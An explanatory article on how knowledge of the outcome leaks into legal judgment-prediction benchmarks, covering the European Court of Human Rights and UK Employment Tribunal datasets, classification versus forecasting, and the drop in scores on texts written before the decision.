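# Outcome leakage and construct validity in benchmarks of expert judgment

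## What these benchmarks claim to measure and how an outcome can leak into them

In a benchmark of expert judgment, an AI system receives a case that a professional once had to decide and must give the answer that later became known. The case may be a lawsuit, a patient with unexplained symptoms or an experiment that nobody had yet run. Researchers like this format because courts and laboratories have already supplied the answers, so grading takes little work. But the people who wrote up the cases often knew the answers when they did so.

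The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the states that ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. In June 2014, in a case called Arki against Hungary, it asked the Hungarian government whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the question. In the task set by *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019), a model reads the facts of a case and predicts "violation" or "no violation". For a complaint like this one, the answer "violation" would be scored as correct if the Court's judgment found a violation. But the facts come from the Court's own judgments, as *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) notes of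 two datasets of this kind. The Court wrote those judgments after deciding the cases, so a lawyer advising the prisoners in 2014 would not have had such a text to read.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In practice, the task consists of an input and a label, and a careful designer adds a human baseline. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek et al., 2024) presents a benchmark with all of these parts, built from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between employees and employers.

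The input is a short statement of a case's facts and claims, which Xie and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 extract from the tribunal's written decision. The label is one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other", which covers procedural endings. A doctoral candidate in law read the full judgment for each of the 1,371 test cases and assigned the label.

Labelling outcomes requires interpretation. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a later study of the same tribunal, instructs annotators to record "failed on merits" when a judge "dismissed" a claim after a full hearing that found it baseless, and also when the judgment gives no ground for the loss. Some of a model's errors on such a test may therefore be due to the labelling convention.

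Two doctoral candidates specialising in employment law provided the human baseline. They read the same facts and claims as the models and predicted every test case, under instructions not to look the cases up. On average, they were right 69.3 percent of the time. They agreed moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, a version of Google's T5 that Xie and colleagues trained on 11,838 other cases from the tribunal, was right 62.4 percent of the time.

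### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Those percentages are accuracies, meaning the share of cases in which the answer matches the label. Accuracy misleads when one outcome is much more common than the others. Suppose a court finds a violation in 80 of 100 test cases. Model A answers "violation" every time and scores 80 percent without using the case text. Model B correctly labels 70 of the 80 violations and 14 of the 20 non-violations. Its accuracy is 84 percent, so the two models look almost equally good.

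F1 separates them. Researchers compute it for one outcome at a time, from two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's answers of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases of that kind that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model B answers "no violation" 24 times and is right 14 times, so its precision is 14/24, or 0.58. It finds 14 of the 20 actual "no violation" cases, so its recall is 0.70. Its F1 is 0.64 for "no violation" and 0.90 for "violation". Model A's F1 is 0.89 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation", because it finds none of the "no violation" cases. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. It is 0.77 for Model B and 0.44 for Model A.

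The choice of average can change how models rank in published results. Xie and colleagues reported a weighted F1, in which common outcomes count for more. Their scores for each outcome can also be used to calculate macro-F1, and the class sizes can be used to compare the models with a predictor that always gives the most common answer. The models are from an earlier generation and are included only to illustrate the metrics.

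| Predictor | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal experts (average of two) | 0.693 | 0.672 | 0.475 |
| T5, trained on tribunal cases | 0.624 | 0.564 | 0.375 |
| GPT-3.5, shown five similar cases | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4, shown two similar cases | 0.540 | 0.551 | 0.439 |
| "Claimant loses" every time | 0.451 | 0.280 | 0.155 |
| BERT, trained on tribunal cases | 0.446 | 0.427 | 0.344 |

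T5 has the highest accuracy and weighted F1 of the models, but a lower macro-F1 than both GPT models because it almost never correctly identifies a partial win. Only 11 cases are labelled "other", yet they carry a quarter of the weight in macro-F1. BERT, an older language model, beats the random guessing that Xie and colleagues used as a baseline (24.1 percent accuracy), but it is slightly less accurate than always answering "claimant loses".

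All three metrics only compare answers with labels, so a model that infers the right verdict from the wording of the facts gets the same credit as one that reaches it by weighing the claim.

### Construct validity

Whether a high score is evidence of judgment depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which its scores reflect the ability it is said to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to assess tests of things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

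Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, use the bar exam to illustrate construct validity. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated exam. The exam is supposed to measure readiness to serve clients. Inferring readiness from a human candidate's score assumes that people who can answer the questions can also do much of the other work lawyers do. That assumption is shaky even for humans, because the exam overweights subject knowledge and underweights practical skill. It is weaker still for language models, because they are best at recalling subject matter. A test can therefore measure the wrong thing even when none of its answers have leaked.

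Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark designers handle construct validity. Twenty-nine expert reviewers coded 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, though the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. About a third of the papers (32.4 percent) compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Just over half (53.4 percent) offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers accepted even a designer's suggestion that the test captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

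The employment tribunal benchmark looks respectable by these standards. It has real disputes, a defined task and a human baseline, and its designers discuss its limitations at length. Yet a benchmark could follow all eight recommendations that Bean and colleagues draw from their review and still use case descriptions written by someone who knew the answer. Their checklist covers contamination, sampling and error analysis, but has no item on whether the writer of the input already knew the label.

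### Leakage as a general fault in machine learning

Leakage was a problem in predictive modelling long before language models. In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman and colleagues gave the standard general definition of leakage as the introduction of information about a prediction's target that should not be legitimately available to the modeller. They cited leakage in public data-mining competitions held in 2010 and 2011, and recommended strictly separating the data a model learns from and the data it predicts on.

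A decade later Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 22 review papers that reported leakage, affecting 294 studies in 17 fields. They regard the count as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. In their case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method, but the advantage almost disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields. One of the worst entries is for law, where a review of 171 papers found pitfalls in 156.

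Kapoor and Narayanan sort leaks into eight types under three headings. In the first, training and test data overlap. In the second, the test data come from a different population than the one the scientific claim is about. In the third, the model uses an illegitimate input, as when researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. The third heading has no subtypes, because deciding which inputs are legitimate for a given task requires knowledge of the field.

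Outcome leakage occurs when a test input contains information about the answer that would not have been available when a real judgment had to be made. Most outcome leakage belongs to the category of illegitimate inputs. It usually comes from post-outcome text, which is a case description written or edited after the decision, diagnosis or result was known. Pre-outcome text is a case description finalized before then.

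Whether using the full text of a judgment counts as outcome leakage depends on what the researcher claims to measure. Researchers can use the full text without any leak if they are sorting finished judgments by result to study which factors went with which rulings. Medvedeva and colleagues call this classification and consider it useful in principle. There is a leak if researchers present the same score as a measure of forecasting, because a litigant would have to forecast without the judgment.

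### Four ways in

The simplest way for an outcome to leak is for the input text to state it. Employment tribunal judgments often begin with a summary of the decision, so a model given the whole document is also given the outcome. Xie and colleagues removed explicit statements of the outcome from their input, and for that reason called their task "prediction" rather than "classification".

The outcome can still leak into a benchmark after the verdict is deleted, because knowing the outcome can affect which facts a writer includes and how the writer phrases them. A judge who has decided against a claimant may leave out details that no longer matter, or dwell on the ones that settled the case. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their data knew the result when they wrote, and that the sentiment of the judges' words may hint at it. GPT-4 could have introduced further leakage, because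 it extracted the facts from decisions that contained the verdict and recorded the outcome in the same pass.

Selection can operate on whole cases as well as on sentences. Xie and colleagues started with 52,339 tribunal cases and kept the 19,090 whose decisions ran to more than one page, because the one-page decisions mostly recorded withdrawals, defaults and other procedural endings. They then dropped the cases in which GPT-4 had found no substantial facts or claims, which left 14,582. These steps are sensible for building a dataset, but they limit the benchmark to claims that ended in a long judgment, and a worker deciding whether to bring a claim cannot know in advance that it will end that way.

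The third way an outcome can leak is through conversation. In some medical benchmarks, the model has to question a simulated patient. If the program playing the patient has access to the diagnosis, its replies can reveal it even when the opening description does not.

The fourth is contamination, which means that the case or its outcome appeared in the model's training data. A contaminated model can recall the answer even when the case description contains only information from before the outcome.

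Splitting the data by date, one of two common safeguards, does little against the second route. Chalkidis and colleagues trained on human rights cases up to 2013 and tested on cases from 2014 to 2018, so the model could not learn from cases later than those it was tested on. But as Medvedeva and colleagues point out, the test inputs still came from finished judgments, so the task remained classification. Even with a date split, the court wrote up each case after deciding it.

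The other safeguard is the human baseline. The two experts in the tribunal study read the same extracted facts as the models, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have picked up the same hints. If so, the leak raised both the human and model scores, and it can't be detected from the gap between them. The scores are even harder to interpret for the cases that the experts marked as low-confidence, where T5 was right 53.5 percent of the time and the experts 47.7 percent. T5 may have learned something about how the tribunal treats certain claims, or about how judges write when they are about to reject one, and the scores fit either explanation.

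## How a court's statement of facts comes to reflect its decision

The argument over hints in judges' wording began with *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). The paper reported that a simple program could be used to identify from the text of a case whether the Court had found a violation, with an average accuracy of 79 percent. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, objected that this was not prediction, because the Court had released the text and the decision together.

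### What the 2016 study did

The Court's judgments follow a fixed order. A section headed "Procedure" records how the application moved through the Court. "The facts" has two parts: "The circumstances of the case", which covers the applicant's story and how the domestic courts dealt with it, and "Relevant law", which is mostly national legislation. "The law" summarises both sides' arguments and gives the Court's reasons. The operative provisions at the end state the result. Aletras and colleagues automatically split each judgment into these sections and discarded the operative provisions to keep the result out of their program's input.

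They downloaded English-language cases from HUDOC, the Court's online database, under three articles of the Convention: 250 cases on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment (Article 3), 80 on fair trials (Article 6) and 254 on private and family life (Article 8). For each article they took every case with the rarer outcome and drew the same number at random from the rest. The Court had found a violation in half of the resulting 584 cases, so guessing would score 50 percent.

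This sample looks little like the Court's workload. In 2015 the Court delivered 891 judgments on the merits, while single judges rejected some 78,700 applications that the Court does not report. The sample is also small compared with what HUDOC holds. A referee with a legal background found at least 900 Article 6 cases without a violation in a basic search, according to PeerJ's *Review History* (2016), the journal's public record of the peer review. That would have allowed a balanced set of 1,800 cases instead of 80.

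The program worked from word counts. After removing very common words, the researchers listed the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words (n-grams) and represented each text by how often each n-gram occurred in it. They also grouped n-grams with similar patterns of frequency across the cases into 30 clusters, or topics. One cluster, which they labelled "Detention conditions", contains "prison", "food" and "overcrowding".

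A linear support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, turned these numbers into an answer. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the frequencies of the n-grams or topics in a case, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means "violation" and a negative score means "no violation". Training finds the weights that separate known violations from known non-violations by the widest margin, while tolerating some errors. Under Article 3, the detention topic had a weight of +11.7 and a topic about prison sentences had a weight of −17.4. The latter fits the Court's case law, since long sentences do not usually violate Article 3.

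The researchers divided the cases into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served once as the test. Aletras and colleagues reported these average accuracies:

| Input | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Procedure | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Circumstances | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
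| Relevant law | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Facts (circumstances and relevant law) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Law | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Topics | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Topics and circumstances | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The table supports a narrower claim than the researchers' abstract, which calls the formal facts of a case the most important predictive factor. The circumstances scored highest among the sections, at 0.76, but the full facts section scored only 0.73, the same as "Procedure", which contains little about the alleged violation. The three-point lead is also small, given that the standard deviation across the ten rounds ranged from 5 to 15 points. Reaching 79 percent also required the topics, which, according to Pasquale and Cashwell, the researchers built from entire opinions. If so, the best model also had access to the wording of the Court's legal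 reasoning.

The researchers cautiously took the low score for "Law" as support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no "Law" section in the data. The researchers explain that these were inadmissible cases, which end without a violation, but that can't account for all of them. The balanced sample contained only 292 non-violations, and the figures for each article imply that at least 68 violation cases also lacked the section. Because the classifier had no "Law" text for most cases, its score of 0.62 is poor evidence about how much legal reasons matter.

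### How drafting changes the facts

A court's statement of facts takes shape over the course of a lawsuit, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023) describe in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Each side gives its own account and revises it in response to the other's. Witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. Where accounts conflict, the court must decide which to accept. It then writes down only the facts that bear on the legal rules it considers relevant.

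An invented case can serve as an illustration. A man spends 94 days in a remand prison and complains of inhuman conditions. He says that six men shared his cell of 18 square metres, while the government says there were usually four. The file also shows that he twice wrote to the prison governor without getting an answer, that he had an hour outdoors each day, that he saw a doctor when he asked to, and that he had an old conviction for theft. A court that has found a violation might write:

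> The applicant spent 94 days in a cell of 18 square metres, which he shared with five other men. He could leave it for one hour a day. He wrote to the prison governor on two occasions and received no reply.

A court that has found no violation might write, about the same man:

> The applicant spent 94 days in the remand prison. His cell measured 18 square metres and usually held four detainees. He had outdoor exercise every day, and a doctor examined him at his request.

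Neither statement contains a verdict or a loaded word, but both present the number of men in the cell as settled, when settling it was part of the court's job. Both omit the old conviction because it has no bearing on the complaint. The unanswered letters appear only in the statement that supports a violation, and the doctor appears only in the other. Both include the daily hour outdoors, one as a measure of confinement and the other as a benefit. If judges often write this way, a program that counts words can learn to associate unanswered letters with one outcome and medical visits with the other, without using any of the law on prison conditions.

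An early account of a case can differ from the final one because it lacks the government's side, as well as because of hindsight. In their 2021 work on pending applications, Medvedeva and colleagues point out that the Court's early summary of a complaint gives only the applicant's side, whereas the final judgment also reflects the government's. The judges had the government's evidence before they decided, so a benchmark presented as a test of whether a model can judge like the Court may fairly include that evidence, but not the Court's conclusion about whom to believe. In a benchmark presented as a test of advice to someone who has not yet applied, even the government's evidence would be a leak.

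### The defence of the 2016 data

Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court itself formulates the circumstances of the case, that this involves judging which facts are relevant, and that the text might therefore be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They used the text of judgments because they had no access to the applications and briefs the parties had submitted. They added that if those documents are similar enough to the text of judgments, the method could forecast outcomes from them.

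This caveat came out of peer review. According to PeerJ's published review record, the first draft claimed to use only text available to the judges before they made any comments or decisions. The law referee replied that judges, their assistants and the Court's registry prepare the judgments, and that it would not be unusual for them to frame the facts in light of the result they expect. The referee considered it "dangerously naive" to treat such a section as an objective record. The authors then added the caveat and three reasons to think the problem was limited. The referee rejected all three in the next round, and the journal accepted the paper after further wording changes.

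Pasquale and Cashwell brought the objection to a wider legal audience, after headlines such as the BBC's "Could AI replace judges and lawyers?". They compared the study to "predicting" whether a judge ate cereal yesterday from a nutritional report on what was on the plate at the time. Almost any judge, they argued, writes the facts knowing which version will best support the ruling. They called the two resulting distortions cherry-picking (highlighting favourable facts) and lemon-dropping (leaving out unfavourable ones).

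The most substantial of the three defences is that the Court has limited powers to establish facts and relies on the findings of domestic courts in the vast majority of cases. A summary copied from a domestic court would predate the Court's decision and could not reflect it, but a Court that relies on domestic findings can still choose which of them to repeat. The referee added that the Court answers different legal questions from the domestic courts. A national appeal court may ask whether a conviction is unsafe, while the Court asks whether the trial violated a Convention right, so different facts may matter to it. The referee also asked why, if the Court follows domestic summaries so closely, the model was not tested on those. Aletras and colleagues did not have that material, and they did not estimate how closely the Court follows it. Their defence makes it less likely that the Court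 settles factual disputes in its own way, but does little to show that its choice of which facts to include is independent of its decision.

They also argued that the Court cannot openly show bias, so it has to word its summaries neutrally and is unlikely to omit crucial events. Pasquale and Cashwell replied that a court that cannot admit to bias has a reason to hide it. That may be right, but it depends on suspecting the judges of bias. The referee argued that even unbiased judges may quite rationally emphasise the facts they know will be significant, because they are also reaching the legal conclusion. As the two invented statements show, a program that counts words can pick up this emphasis even when the tone is neutral.

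The remaining defence is that the parties rarely dispute the facts as the Court presents them, only their legal significance. The authors based this on what they called a "cursory examination" of many cases. Even if it holds, two parties can agree that every sentence in a summary is true and still disagree about which facts it should include. This defence would also be hard to extend to other benchmarks. Medvedeva and McBride note that in lower courts the parties generally dispute the facts and the court has to resolve the dispute. Employment tribunals, whose decisions supply the benchmark described earlier, regularly have to do so.

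Aletras and colleagues conceded that their three reasons did not rule out indirect bias in how the Court formulates the facts, but their critics did not measure how large the effect was. Pasquale and Cashwell also suggested that, with enough variables, even data about the judges' breakfasts or shirt buttons might yield 79 percent accuracy by coincidence. This argument is weak because Aletras and colleagues scored their program on cases it had not seen in training, and a coincidence in nine tenths of the data would not usually recur in the last tenth. The program had very likely learned something real about the Court's judgments. It remained unclear how much of this a reader could have found in documents written before the decision, and later tests on such documents mostly produced much lower scores.

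### Identification, classification and forecasting

Part of the dispute was over the word "predict". In machine learning, a model predicts whenever it labels an example outside its training data, even if the label has been public for years, whereas lawyers use the word for future events. In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols therefore proposed separate names for three tasks.

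In outcome identification, a program finds a verdict stated in the text. *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, by Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues, describes experiments meant to replace the manual collection of eviction judgments. One picked out the eviction cases from everything the Dutch courts had published, and another determined how each case ended. The verdict belongs in the input for work like this because the purpose is to extract it.

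Outcome classification ("categorisation" in the 2022 paper) uses text that was written after the decision but leaves out the verdict. The study by Aletras and colleagues is an example.

Outcome forecasting uses text that existed before the decision. Only a forecasting test can show how useful a program would be to someone whose case is still open.

The test data determine which task a study has performed. Medvedeva and McBride accept training a forecasting model on finished judgments, and think it might even help, provided the test uses only material from before the decision. The material available depends on who is using the forecast. A person considering an application to Strasbourg has their own account and the domestic courts' rulings, normally in the language of their country. A law firm has its written submissions. The summary that the Court publishes when it informs a government of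 a complaint could help an applicant decide whether to settle, but it comes too late to help them decide whether to apply.

In *Using machine learning to predict decisions*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2019) left out the parts of judgments that contained arguments or decisions, because they wanted to use only information available before the Court ruled. Their average accuracy was 75 percent across nine articles of the Convention. Two years later, Medvedeva and colleagues described the task as classification rather than prediction, because the remaining text still came from finished judgments.

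*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) presents experiments on Indian judgments that give models only the kinds of information that would be available when a case comes before the court, such as facts, statutes, precedents and arguments. Whether the experiments amount to forecasting also depends on who wrote the statement of facts, and when.

### How common the fault is

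Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers, published in English between 2014 and August 2023, whose authors claimed to predict court decisions. At least 27 concerned the European Court of Human Rights and 78 concerned Chinese courts. Only 12 of the 171 papers (7 percent) used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those used text. Two of the seven used summaries that the European Court of Human Rights publishes while cases are pending, two used lower-court decisions to forecast appeal outcomes, and three used claims, complaints or briefs. Most of the other five relied on coded variables, such as those experts record for each US Supreme Court case.

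Three other papers might have qualified, but their data were private, so the reviewers could not tell when the information had become available. One of them used the value of the claim as an input, which would be legitimate if it meant the sum the claimant had asked for, but not if it meant the sum established during the proceedings. Excluding these three papers and the 12 suitable ones leaves 156, the figure for law in Princeton University's running list.

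The survey's reviewers judged each paper by its description of the data and did not rerun the experiments. Their count shows how often researchers tested something other than forecasting, but not how much the choice of data raised any particular score.

Shared datasets help explain why the fault is so widespread. Medvedeva and McBride name three whose inputs come from finished judgments: CAIL2018, which contains more than two million Chinese cases; the European Court of Human Rights tasks in LexGLUE, a set of tests of legal language understanding; and ILDC, a collection of Indian court cases. They argue that once a field adopts such a dataset as a benchmark, researchers and policymakers come to treat its scores as meaningful measures of forecasting. They knew of no evidence that better scores on these datasets lead to better forecasts of future judgments.

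ILDC, a dataset of about 34,000 documents, shows how far a benchmark can be from its intended use. Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)* describes a task in which a model receives the facts and other details of a case, predicts whether the court granted the appeal, and identifies the sentences that led to the decision. The designers hope to help judges with India's backlog of pending cases without replacing them. But a pending case has no judgment yet from which to extract the facts, so a high score on ILDC would not establish how well a model could help with the backlog.

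In their survey, Medvedeva and McBride report that most systems receive the facts section of a judgment, and sometimes the court's reasoning too, while the verdict serves as the label. The verdict appears in the same judgment, but usually not in the part that the model reads. Readers sometimes take the survey to describe a cruder fault. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, summarise it by saying that most of the papers use judgment text that includes the verdict, so that the model has access to the answer. The distinction affects the remedy, because deleting text fixes only the cruder fault.

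Aletras and colleagues removed the operative provisions from their 2016 data, believing this kept information about the outcome from their models. Medvedeva and colleagues reported in 2021 that the input still contained arguments by the Court that referred to the outcome, which made the results too optimistic. They described this as a data extraction problem. However, Aletras and colleagues had included some of the Court's reasoning deliberately, by testing the "Law" section and the full case as inputs.

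The word lists in the 2016 paper are consistent with this report. Under Article 3, the topic that counted most strongly towards a violation includes "damage", "pecuniary" and "compensation". The Court awards compensation only after finding a violation, so these words may come from the part of a judgment that deals with the award. They could also come from descriptions of an applicant's earlier lawsuit in a national court, so the list does not prove that the outcome leaked in this way.

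Medvedeva and colleagues could not reproduce the 2016 results exactly because the application numbers of the cases were unavailable. When they applied the same methods to the same amount of data, and then to more, their scores were also consistently lower. Without the original list of cases, no one can tell how much of the difference came from the extraction error and how much from the choice of cases.

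## How far scores fall when the text was written before the decision

To measure how much a court's hindsight raises a model's score, researchers need two descriptions of the same case, one written before the decision and one after it. The European Court of Human Rights publishes both for some of its cases. In 2021, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues used these descriptions for a paired-text comparison in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*. In this comparison, the same kinds of model predict the outcomes of the same cases from each description.

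### The Strasbourg comparison

The Court dismisses most applications without investigating them, often because they arrived late or failed some other formal requirement. It sends about 15 to 20 percent of all applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the facts and some questions. The Court publishes this document, known as a communicated case, often years before it rules. The question to Hungary about cramped prison conditions comes from one of these documents. After the government replies and the Court considers both sides, the Court writes a new statement of the facts in its judgment.

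Medvedeva and colleagues matched communicated cases to judgments by application number. When the Court had decided several communicated cases in one judgment, they kept one of the cases at random. When it had split one case across several judgments, they labelled the case "violation" if any of those judgments found a violation, and kept a random judgment with the same label. They counted a breach of any article of the Convention as a violation, and labelled applications "no violation" if the Court had rejected them as inadmissible on their merits.

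The comparison covered each year from 2016 to 2020, using models trained on decisions from 2000 up to the year before. The training data excluded the oldest violation cases, as many as needed to make both outcomes equally common. Each model was trained and tested on the same type of text, either communicated cases or judgment facts.

The simplest model was a support vector machine (SVM), the method used in the 2016 study, which here used sequences of one to five words. LEGAL-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, could process only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each case. Hierarchical BERT (H-BERT) combined up to 128 tokens from each of the first eight facts in a case. All three models are old by now, but the comparison here is between the same model's scores on two texts.

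The table gives macro-F1, with the score on judgment facts first and the score on communicated cases second.

| Test year | Test cases | SVM | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 447 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| 2017 | 503 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.64 |
| 2018 | 519 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.64 |
| 2019 | 540 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
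| 2020 | 509 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

In their 2023 survey, Medvedeva and McBride summarise this comparison by reporting that the best model scored 0.92 on judgment facts and 0.64 on the earlier documents. These are H-BERT's scores for 2019, the year of its largest drop. From 2016 to 2018 its scores fell by between 0.16 and 0.18, and in 2020 it scored slightly higher on the earlier documents than on judgment facts. The average drop across all fifteen pairs in the table is 0.15, or 0.19 without 2020. The SVM did better than H-BERT on the earlier documents in 2019, scoring 0.65.

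In 2020, forecasting stayed about as hard as before, but classification became much less accurate. H-BERT recognised 38 percent of violations from judgment facts, down from 93 percent in 2019. The researchers checked the length and vocabulary of the texts, the mix of countries, the number of cases and the Court's policies, found no explanation, and treated the year as an anomaly. A change in drafting habits could explain the fall if the model relied on them, but the researchers saw no change in the format of the judgments. While the 2020 results remain unexplained, the size of the drop from classification to forecasting in any single year deserves little weight.

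The forecasts were weak in absolute terms. The SVM got 67 percent of the 2019 communicated cases right, compared with 58 percent for always answering "violation". In 2020 it got 65 percent right, compared with 67 percent for always answering "violation", although its macro-F1 was still much higher.

The choice of text also affected which model looked best. On judgment facts, both neural models beat the SVM in every year except 2020, by as much as 0.13. On communicated cases, H-BERT never beat the SVM by more than 0.02, and LEGAL-BERT never beat it. A developer who compared the models on judgment text would have chosen a more complex model whose advantage nearly disappears on pending cases.

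### What the drop is made of

The drop combines leakage with the loss of legitimate information, since communicated cases leave out the government's side. The two components can be written out by imagining a third score, for a model that reads the complete case file as it stood the day before the decision:

S(judgment) − S(communicated) = [S(judgment) − S(file)] + [S(file) − S(communicated)]

The first bracket is leakage, and the second is how much the missing legitimate information would have raised the score. Medvedeva and colleagues measured only the two scores on the left. If H-BERT had scored 0.80 on the 2019 files, 0.12 of its 0.28 drop would be leakage, compared with 0.02 if it had scored 0.90.

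Medvedeva and colleagues lean towards leakage as the explanation, citing a test of text length. Judgment facts averaged about 2,000 words and communicated cases about 1,800, so they cut words from the middle of the judgment facts until the lengths roughly matched. The SVM then scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018, compared with 0.79 and 0.78 before the cut. They inferred that the ruling affects how the Court writes the facts. The test rules out length as the explanation, but a shortened judgment still contains much of the government's side, so the test can't separate the effect of leakage from the effect of including that side.

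LEGAL-BERT scored 0.90 on the 2019 judgments even though it read only about the first fifth of an average statement of facts, and the researchers note that the opening facts generally concern procedure and the applicant's background. If the government's evidence were the main thing missing from communicated cases, a model that reads mostly preliminaries should have gained much less from being given judgments instead. The SVM's hundred most heavily weighted features averaged 2.5 words on judgment facts and 1.4 on communicated cases, which would fit a model that had learned stock phrases.

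Some of those phrases may identify the type of document. An application rejected as inadmissible has no judgment, so its facts presumably came from an admissibility decision. If the Court words these decisions differently from judgments, a model could recognise one from its opening lines and answer "no violation" without reading about the complaint. That would be leakage, because the type of document isn't known until the Court has decided the case.

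Measuring the two parts would require the government's observations and the applicant's response, both written before the ruling. Even then, a model might do worse on the raw file just because it is long and disorderly. In a fairer test, lawyers who don't know the result would use the file to write a statement of facts in the Court's usual format. If the model still scored higher on the Court's own version, the difference would be hard to explain except by hindsight.

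For some users the split makes no difference. When a case is communicated, an applicant deciding whether to settle has not yet seen the government's reply, so the whole drop measures how much a score on judgment text overstates the performance they can expect.

Communicated cases are also fairly helpful input for forecasting. The Court writes them in a uniform style and includes questions that often show how it legally characterises the complaint. The judgment facts given to the models did not include these questions. Medvedeva and colleagues expect forecasting from other early sources to be even harder.

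### Forecasts from other early documents

A year before the comparison, *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) described a website that forecasts decisions in communicated cases. Each month the system downloads the Court's new documents, trains on everything except the latest month, and predicts that month's decisions. The database held 4,929 communicated cases with known results, and the researchers added facts from judgments in other cases to enlarge the training set. They reported 75 percent accuracy but gave no baseline.

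According to the 2020 paper, the site's system made each month's predictions after downloading the decisions, and displayed the two side by side. The site is therefore not a record of predictions made in advance, though it is sometimes taken for one. This is still forecasting in the sense used here, because the test inputs predated the rulings and the training data excluded the test month, but readers had to trust the researchers to keep the results out of the model.

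Elsewhere, researchers have used whatever early documents they could get. Branting and colleagues used complaints of misconduct against American lawyers to predict whether the bar association would investigate. Waltl and colleagues predicted the outcomes of German tax appeals from the decisions under appeal, and de Menezes-Neto and Clementino did the same in Brazil. Semo and colleagues worked from plaintiffs' claims, and McConnell and colleagues from complaints. In *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues predicted summary judgments, which are rulings without a trial, from the parties' briefs. Medvedeva and her co-authors quote the scores below in their 2021 comparison and 2023 survey. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

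| Study | What the model read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Branting and colleagues | Text of the misconduct complaint | Weighted F1 0.52 |
| Branting and colleagues | Complaint and background data | Weighted F1 0.55 |
| Branting and colleagues | Allegation codes added by intake staff | Weighted F1 0.70 |
| Waltl and colleagues | Lower-court tax decisions | F1 0.57 |
| De Menezes-Neto and Clementino | Lower-court decisions | MCC 0.37 |
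| Semo and colleagues | Plaintiffs' claims | Accuracy 67% |
| McConnell and colleagues | Complaints | Accuracy 61% |
| Tippett and colleagues | Parties' briefs | MCC 0.48 |

These numbers can't be ranked because the tasks have different outcomes and base rates, but they are far below the accuracies above 90 percent that many studies of finished judgments report. Easier courts or larger datasets will explain some of the gap, so the paired comparison is better evidence than any survey of scores.

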